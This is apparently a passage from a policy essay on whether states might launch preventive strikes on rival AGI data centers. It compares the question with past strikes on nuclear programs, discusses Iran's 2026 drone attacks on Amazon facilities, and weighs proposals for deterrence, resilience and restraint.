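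*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an editorial in the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times, compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It also called the idea a "preemptive strike", although an attack on a country that is still developing AGI would be preventive. The editorial quoted Stokes as saying that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" and treated this as an admission that he wanted to influence policy. He more plausibly meant that officials should understand the technology before deciding what to do about it. Even so, the editorial illustrates a drawback of publishing such a study. Chinese officials can read it too, and they now have another reason to protect or hide their data centers, whether or not Washington plans to attack them.

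Stokes acknowledges that the stages may blur together because AGI might emerge gradually, in a way outsiders cannot observe. If so, the United States might not know when China was close to AGI, which is when a preventive strike would matter most. At an event on 3 September, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such a strike. He also acknowledged that American intelligence agencies had for decades not been organized to spy for technical secrets.

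### Iran's drones and Amazon's data centers

Iranian Shahed 136 drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes fires, power outages, and further damage as firefighters put out the flames.

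Accounts differ on how a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that drones or missiles struck all three sites. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, and Just Security also describes it as probably indirect. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site. Indirect damage is consistent with deliberate targeting if a drone aimed at the data center narrowly missed, but Iran may also have claimed an accident as a success.

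The attacks disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Amazon advised its customers to back up their data or move their work to data centers elsewhere. Its sites in the Emirates were still not working normally on 11 March.

Fars said Iran attacked the data centers "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. But destroying a building seems unlikely to reveal how its computers had been used. RUSI suggests three motives that seem more plausible. Iran may have wanted to discourage foreign companies from investing in the Gulf states, which were counting on data centers to make them less dependent on oil. It may also have wanted to warn the technology companies that serve the American and Israeli militaries, and to make ordinary people feel the war's effects by disrupting their daily lives. Iranian media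 later published lists of other possible targets, including infrastructure belonging to Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

None of these motives involves stopping a rival from building advanced AI, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain was threatening to overtake Iran with AGI. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and it hit sites that sold computing to banks and delivery companies. The Emirates plan to host what would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, and the attacks could still slow the growth of AI in the Gulf by frightening investors. But that would be a side effect of punishing American allies.

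AI may have been a smaller factor in Iran's choice of targets. Kahn notes reports that the US military used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, for intelligence work during the strikes on Iran, and that the model runs on Amazon's cloud. Claude may not have run in the buildings Iran hit, since the Pentagon generally requires its cloud contractors to keep its data in the United States. RUSI thinks Iran probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used these sites. Just Security found no public information on whether the attacks affected US operations, though TechRadar claims they knocked American warfighting capabilities offline.

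### Were the data centers lawful targets?

Just Security examines the attacks under the law of armed conflict, which applies to both sides no matter who started the war. An attacker may hit only military objectives. A data center counts as one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage. A site that runs military AI or stores intelligence for planners would qualify, but a site that trained an AI model before the war and no longer supports the model would not.

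The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt about a building's use must treat it as civilian. The attacker must also settle the question before it attacks. Iran's stated reason would therefore make the strikes harder to defend, because if Iran attacked the data centers to find out what they were for, it had not done what the law requires.

Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count civilian losses inside a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective, so the loss of civilian servers inside does not count against the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants the attacker to weigh that loss against the military advantage. Under either view, an attacker must consider foreseeable physical harm outside the building, such as deaths after a hospital loses its computer systems. Losing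 access to bank accounts for a few days generally does not count. Just Security does not conclude whether the Iranian attacks were lawful, because too little is publicly known about who was using the data centers.

This analysis would help only partly in judging whether a strike on an AGI project is legal. In peacetime, the attacker would first have to justify using force at all, and a preventive strike usually fails that test. If the two countries were already at war, lawyers would still have to decide whether a data center offers a definite military advantage now when it might only produce one later.

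### How vulnerable are they?

The attacks showed that an ordinary data center has little protection against weapons from the air. Fences and cameras help keep out intruders, but the buildings are large, easy to see, and dependent on cooling and power equipment that often stands outside. Joe Dominguez, the head of the energy company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could destroy, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*. His price for the drone is probably too low, since public estimates for a Shahed are usually in the tens of thousands of dollars, but even at $50,000 per drone, the facility would cost as much as 400,000 of them.

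Dominguez also assumes that one drone could destroy the whole facility, which the attacks did not show. They caused fires and outages, and the publicly known damage is mostly interrupted service. The sites were just across the Gulf from Iran, whereas most large Chinese and American data centers are deep inside their countries. Governments can also add air defenses. Chris McGuire, a former American official, has suggested missile defense for data centers in the Middle East.

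The outages are also a poor guide to how long an attack would delay an AI project. Amazon's customers could move to other data centers because most of them needed only a small part of one. A developer who lost a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need another of similar size, and might wait much longer for it. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training. If a copy survived elsewhere, they could resume training from it once they had the chips. A finished model could also run in data centers that the attacker had not considered worth targeting.

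## How far the nuclear cases apply to AI data centers

A developer can copy a finished AI model and run it somewhere else, which nobody can do with a reactor. But nuclear programs also differ from one another. Osirak was one building, and Iraq never replaced it. By June 2025 Iran had several plants, some of them deep underground, and a stock of uranium that workers could move by road. AI development has a few similarities to Osirak and more to Iran's program. It differs from both in that the countries most likely to attack each other's data centers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

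### Can an attacker see the threshold?

Israel planned the Osirak raid around the date when Iraq would fuel the reactor. While inspectors had access to Iran's plants, governments knew how much uranium Iran had enriched to 60 percent. Nobody has agreed on a comparable sign that a country is about to reach AGI, and there may not be one. The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, argues that AI improves continuously and that no single threshold gives a country a decisive or permanent advantage. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), an interview with the researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, Frelinger expects AI to develop unevenly across fields, so a system might write software better than any person and still plan military operations poorly.

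CNAS wants the US government to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. The inputs are easier to track, because outsiders can see a large building and estimate how much power it uses. But a gigawatt data center looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Photographs of the fuel tubes in Syria's reactor showed what the building was for, but a photograph of server racks would reveal far less about a data center's purpose. Performance is even harder to track, because a developer can release a weaker model and keep a stronger one to itself.

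*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it makes rivals cut corners on safety. Iran's case supports Kreps's concern about misjudgment, since the loss of inspectors made other governments' suspicions harder to dispel. It does not support a faster race without openness, which would leave governments with the same doubts and less time to resolve them.

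Among the nuclear cases, Iran's program after the inspectors left is the closest to AI in how hard it is to monitor. AI is probably harder, because the IAEA at least knew how much uranium it was looking for.

### Is any one site indispensable?

A large training run resembles a reactor while it lasts, because it depends on one cluster of perhaps 100,000 GPUs. A country's whole AI industry does not. The largest American technology companies expect to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. At $20 billion each, the price that the head of Constellation gave for a single facility, that would pay for about 33 of them in one year. (This is only a rough guide, because some of the money goes to equipment for existing sites.)

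China's industry is also divided among competitors. The Cipher Brief describes ByteDance, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek as commercial rivals with different business models and argues against treating them as one centrally planned project. Bombing the leading company's cluster would leave the others running, and they might be only a few months behind.

AI therefore looks more like Iran's dispersed program than like Osirak, and it may be harder to disable than Iran's program was. Iran's plants did different jobs in a sequence, so losing the conversion plant at Isfahan could hold up work elsewhere, whereas large data centers can mostly do one another's work. But if AGI required a cluster far larger than any other in the country, an attacker who could identify that cluster would have a target much more like the Osirak reactor.

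### How much time would a strike gain?

The loss of Osirak lasted because France declined to rebuild it. A Chinese company that relied on restricted American chips might have similar trouble replacing them after a strike, although the export controls are becoming less effective, according to the Cipher Brief.

The delay also depends on how much spare computing power the developer can find. Suppose a training run needs three months on 100,000 GPUs, and an attacker destroys the cluster after two. If the developer has saved a recent copy of the model elsewhere, one month of work remains. On another cluster of 50,000 GPUs that work takes two months, so the strike delays the model by one month. On 10,000 GPUs it takes ten months, and the delay is nine months. An attacker who wanted the longer delay would have to destroy most of the spare clusters too, which would mean a much larger air campaign.

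How much a delay matters depends on the gap between the rivals. The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over China at two to three months, down from more than a year. That is one article's estimate, and the size of the lead depends on which abilities are compared. If the estimate is roughly right, a strike that delayed China's best developer by one month would lengthen the American lead by between a third and a half. China would have to delay the Americans by more than three months to overtake them, and would have to do this to every American company that was ahead.

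The months of delay from a strike matter far more if automated research has sped up AI progress. The case for a strike is therefore strongest if progress is about to become extremely fast, but that is also the hardest thing for an attacker to know in advance.

### What survives outside the building

A trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, preserve the work of training, just as uranium enriched to 60 percent preserves the work of enrichment. Iran could move its uranium but not copy it, while a developer can keep copies of the weights in several countries. Some developers, including Alibaba, also publish their weights, and bombing Alibaba's data centers would not remove the copies that others have downloaded. The Cipher Brief reports that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them.

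Copies of an AI model are of limited use without chips, just as uranium enriched to 60 percent needs some centrifuges before it reaches weapons grade. A country that had lost most of its data centers could still run an advanced model, but perhaps too few copies to do much research. Its engineers would also survive unless the attacker tried to kill them. Israel tried this in Iran, but Iran had trained many more specialists than Israel could reach. An AI program would resemble Iran's nuclear program in what survived an attack, and would be even harder to eliminate by bombing.

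### Civilian use

The attacks on Amazon's data centers interrupted banking and deliveries across the Gulf, whereas few civilians depended on Osirak, Al-Kibar or Fordow. In the essay collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and visible infrastructure, while the civilian and military uses of AI are often identical. They think this makes ordinary arms control unsuitable for AI.

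Civilian use also makes a strike harder to justify to other governments. An attacker would have trouble proving that a data center was about to produce a decisive military advantage if its owner said it was training a business assistant. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it hard to imagine going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". AI resembles neither nuclear case in its civilian use, although a cluster built only for training, with no outside customers, would come closer.

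### Retaliation between nuclear powers

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other countries bombed them, and only Iran did serious damage in return. The United States and China can destroy each other's cities, so if either bombed the other's data centers, the retaliation could be far worse.

The closest precedent for a strike on a major power is the American decision in 1964 not to attack China's nuclear program. China could not hit American territory then, but President Johnson's advisers still preferred a Chinese nuclear test to an unprovoked attack. The main objections were that bombers might miss some sites and that China would rebuild and might retaliate. These objections would also apply to bombing China's data centers, and China could now retaliate with nuclear missiles.

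One part of the 1964 reasoning may not apply to AI. Robert Johnson, the State Department planner, thought a Chinese bomb would leave the real balance of power unchanged, but some people expect AGI to change it decisively. A president who agreed with them could accept every military lesson of 1964 and still conclude that the stakes were higher now.

Under Powell's condition for war, much depends on whether leaders expect a raid to stay limited. If war would destroy half of what the two states are dividing, the shift in their chances of winning would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible. But if a leader thinks a raid has only a 5 percent chance of starting a war that would destroy 90 percent, the expected destruction is 4.5 percent, and a shift of about 5 points is enough to meet the condition. Nuclear weapons therefore do much less to restrain a leader who is confident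 of controlling what follows a raid.

India bombed targets in Pakistan in 2019 and 2025 without starting a nuclear war, which gives a government some grounds for thinking it could bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centers without starting one. But neither attack threatened anything that Pakistan's government regarded as the basis of its future power. A Chinese or American government that saw its data centers that way would have more reason to escalate, and it could also hit the attacker's data centers in return.

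*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the race to AGI lacks the restraint that nuclear weapons create. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike has a chance π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, costs *I* to attempt, and brings destruction *D* if it fails. Striking is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

With π at 0.9 and *I* at 10, the prize must be worth 122 to justify a first strike if failure would do 1,000 units of harm, and 1,122 if it would do 10,000. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive. In the model's AGI race, the harm from failure, *D*, no longer affects the decision. A state that waits doesn't make disaster less likely, because its rival goes ahead anyway, and the waiting state cannot threaten to retaliate later because the winner dominates it in every domain.

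The model is about racing to deploy AGI rather than bombing data centers, but both depend on whether the losing side could still use its nuclear weapons. James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, thinks it could. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to enable either a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker cannot test its plan beforehand. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that in war generally, an opponent who acts unpredictably can sometimes defeat even a perfect intelligence.

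If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons reduce the incentive to strike a rival's data centers. They make such an attack dangerous, and they limit what a state can lose by coming second in AI, since even a much stronger rival could not safely invade it. They protect less well against pressure over trade, technology or disputed territory, and in Fearon's model that pressure is enough to cause a preventive war.

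Leaders may also not believe him. Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers think AGI can do, whether or not they are right. Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent.

Nuclear deterrence is also weaker against covert attacks. Mueller notes that the source of a large air strike would be obvious, while the source of a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might not be. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on societal warfare describes seven two-hour games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China ran an influence campaign in the United States that escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to identify the attacker in time to respond. A state that feared nuclear retaliation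 would have good reason to choose a covert attack over a missile.

### Is a leader or a follower more likely to attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply research on preventive war to AGI, taking rapid technical progress as given and asking what would follow politically. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, they identify four variables:

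- how the balance of power is expected to shift
- how well the available ways of stopping the rival would work
- what those ways would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, whether as a war or as excessive demands once it is stronger

They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the change to be fast and the first state's lead to last. Slow adoption would reduce the pressure to attack, because a lagging state would have time to catch up.

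RAND also published the study, as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash analyze three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

The nuclear record gives the second finding some support. Israel is widely believed to have had nuclear weapons since the late 1960s, so in Iraq, Syria and Iran it attacked programs that could have ended its regional monopoly. The main counterexample is the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly.

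The difference between leaders and followers has plausible explanations. A state that already has AGI knows it is possible and may have better means of sabotage. A state that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival on the basis of a forecast. But if the gap between the United States and China is two or three months, a monopoly might end before the leading state had decided what to do. Olmert took six months to bomb Syria's reactor, even though he had committed himself on the first day to destroying it.

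*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists preventive war as one of several independent risks of the race. Making AGI reliably obey its developers would not remove this risk, because a rival would fear an obedient AGI at least as much as one that did not obey.

### Objections to mutual sabotage

MAIM is a proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Its supporters think the threat would make an attack unnecessary. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess what MAIM would mean for AI policy.

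Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas a government carrying out MAIM's threat would have to act on evidence about work inside a building. To address this, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would rely on spying and advance warnings. Warnings deter only if the rival believes them, and leaders do not always carry them out. Israel, for example, let Netanyahu's 2012 deadline for Iran pass.

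Critics can also object that sabotage might lead to war. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose starting with covert action and keeping data centers away from cities. This is a reasonable answer to the danger of killing civilians, but it is less convincing as an answer to escalation, because years of sabotage in Iran ended in open attack.

The threat also gives the target a reason to hide its projects, spread them out or finish them sooner. The proposal rests on the claim that sabotaging an AI project is relatively easy, which may be true of large, exposed data centers. But once a rival had announced that it might attack, a developer would try to make its data centers smaller and less exposed. A supporter could reply that hiding and dispersing a project would slow it down, so the threat would partly work even without an attack.

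*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, calls MAIM "compelling" but rejects a world in which great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Defenders of MAIM could reply that restraint, unlike threats, requires each side to trust that the other is holding back.

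### Making data centers harder to destroy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against whatever military uses of AI its rivals develop. It does not propose slowing AI down or winning a race to AGI. The strategy's name comes from nuclear strategy. In a RAND interview, Mueller explains that in the 1950s each superpower feared a surprise attack that would disarm it. By the late 1960s, their arsenals could survive such an attack, so leaders in a crisis no longer had to act at once.

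For AI, resilience would mean "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", which Clark quotes Burdette and Demelash as recommending. In the earlier strike-or-wait examples, such data centers would lower the attacker's chance of success. A drop from 60 to 30 percent would halve the harm an attack could be expected to avert.

But protection takes years to build, and a rival can watch it happen. Barak wanted to bomb Iran before it entered a "zone of immunity", and a government that saw its rival moving GPUs underground could reason the same way. The nuclear precedent is reassuring, since both superpowers made their arsenals survivable and neither attacked while the other was doing so. It would still be safer to add protection gradually, or to start before anyone thinks AGI is close.

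Resilience also undermines MAIM, which depends on data centers staying vulnerable, so a government cannot fully pursue both. It could try to protect its own data centers while keeping its rival's exposed, but the rival would then have a strong reason to protect its own.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience on different grounds. He expects advanced AI to cause repeated accidents, and he thinks countries that handle them well could do better over time than the early leader. Leaders who accepted this would have less reason to see second place as permanent, and so less reason to attack.

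### Agreeing to hold back

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model to work out when two rivals could restrain themselves without directly observing each other's behavior. Each state first decides how closely to supervise its own AI companies. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it complies, races openly or cheats in secret. A state that cannot see what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. In the model, an international agreement therefore requires domestic rules, such as registers of large computing clusters and inspections of data centers.

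Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches, because less time is left to punish a state that cheats. Suppose a state gains 20 units by cheating, the other side has an 80 percent chance of catching it, and it loses 5 units a month for the rest of the race if caught. The expected punishment is 48 units with a year to go, which outweighs the gain from cheating, but only 16 with four months to go, which does not. The RAND researchers suggest agreeing in advance on measures that tie a country's treatment after AGI to its conduct beforehand.

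A state that expects to suffer from an AI catastrophe has its own reason not to cause one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that including risks such as misuse and loss of control in its models could create conditions for cooperation. But in RAND's model, only a good chance of detection deters a state from cheating to arrive first, and fear of catastrophe does not.

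Under the 2015 agreement, Iran could ship its uranium to Russia, and inspectors could confirm that the material had gone. Inspectors could not confirm the surrender of an AI model in the same way, because a government could keep a copy. Chips are a better subject for an agreement because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, although inspectors could miss hidden clusters, just as they could miss hidden centrifuges. Concealing data centers to protect them from attack would make inspection harder.

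### A state that thinks it is about to fall behind for good

Declining-power theory predicts that a state that expects to fall permanently behind a rival in AI will consider attacking, because it gains nothing by waiting. Whether it attacks should depend on the odds of success, the likely retaliation and the alternatives. Stealing the rival's model may be a better alternative than stealing a reactor was, because the thief gets a working copy. A state that could steal the model would not be permanently behind, so the theory would predict that it would try espionage before bombing.

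When a strike carries a small chance of nuclear war, Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory functions can predict a more cautious response to permanent decline, even though the theory might seem to predict a more reckless one because the decline looks like a sure loss. Suppose falling behind would do 100 units of harm, a strike would certainly prevent it, and the only danger is a nuclear war that would do 5,000 units. A leader who maximizes expected value strikes if the chance of nuclear war is below 2 percent. A leader who follows the functions strikes only if it is below about 0.7 percent, because they weight a 1 percent chance as almost 4 percent.

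The numbers are only illustrative. Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1979 that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events, and a leader who treated the chance of nuclear war as zero would see an apparently safe way to avoid a sure loss. Prospect theory could therefore explain unusual caution or unusual recklessness, depending on whether anyone had made the leader think seriously about escalation.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that policymakers with no experience of AGI will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. That doubt offers less protection as officials take AGI more seriously, and CNAS already wants them to rehearse an intervention against China.

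For leaders who take AGI seriously but are unsure about it, the choice between striking now and waiting depends mainly on whether they expect a warning. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a rival's AGI would do 100 units of harm, and that a strike would avert 60 of them but do 10 units of harm itself. Striking now has an expected gain of 0.5 × 60 − 10 = 20. If the state waits, it avoids a pointless attack if AGI turns out not to matter. If AGI does matter, the state can still strike only if it finds out in time, which has probability *r*. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × *r* × (60 − 10), or 25*r*, which is more than 20 only if *r* is above 80 percent. A government that cannot tell where the threshold for AGI lies has little reason to expect such a reliable warning, so it could strike sooner because it is unsure.

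The risk of retaliation reverses this. If the danger of nuclear war adds 15 units to the expected cost of a strike, striking now is worth only 5 and waiting is worth 17.5*r*. Waiting is then better if *r*, the chance of a timely warning, is above 29 percent. If the danger adds more than 20 units, striking now loses more than it gains, and the government should wait even if it has no chance of a warning.

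*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on games in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who saw a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This fits declining-power theory, but a sense of imminent loss would also produce it. The participants also were not risking a real war.

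RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a game called Breakwater that addresses preventive attack directly. The game's designers want to learn when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how beliefs about the timing of AI affect the risks they take. They present their findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. A game like this could distinguish between the two theories, which the historical cases cannot do. The designers could give two groups the same odds and potential losses, tell one group that it was losing a lead and the other that it had always been behind, and see whether the first group attacked more often.

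### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from the nuclear cases | Does it transfer to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders who think a chance to strike is ending may act on a forecast. | Yes | Belief in a permanent first-mover advantage creates the same pressure. |
| What workers can move or hide may matter more than the plant. | Yes, more strongly | Developers can copy model weights as well as move them. |
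| A strike can push a program into secrecy and leave the attacker knowing less. | Yes | A target would have reason to hide its clusters and refuse inspection. |
| Poor odds and possible retaliation can outweigh fear of a rival, as in 1964. | Yes, with higher stakes on both sides | China can now strike American territory, but some leaders may expect more from AGI than their predecessors did from a Chinese bomb. |
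| Destroying one building can delay a program for years. | In part | It could stop a training run, but other clusters and companies would remain. |
| Sabotage can gain time at less risk than bombing. | In part | The source of a cyberattack is hard to prove, but Iran adapted to sabotage and so could an AI developer. |
| Removing material under inspection eases the commitment problem. | In part | Inspectors can count chips but cannot confirm that no copy of a model remains. |
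| An attacker can plan around a visible event, such as the fueling of a reactor. | No | AI has no agreed threshold, and outsiders cannot see what a cluster is training. |
| The target may respond weakly or not at all. | No, for an open attack | The United States and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and against each other's data centers. |
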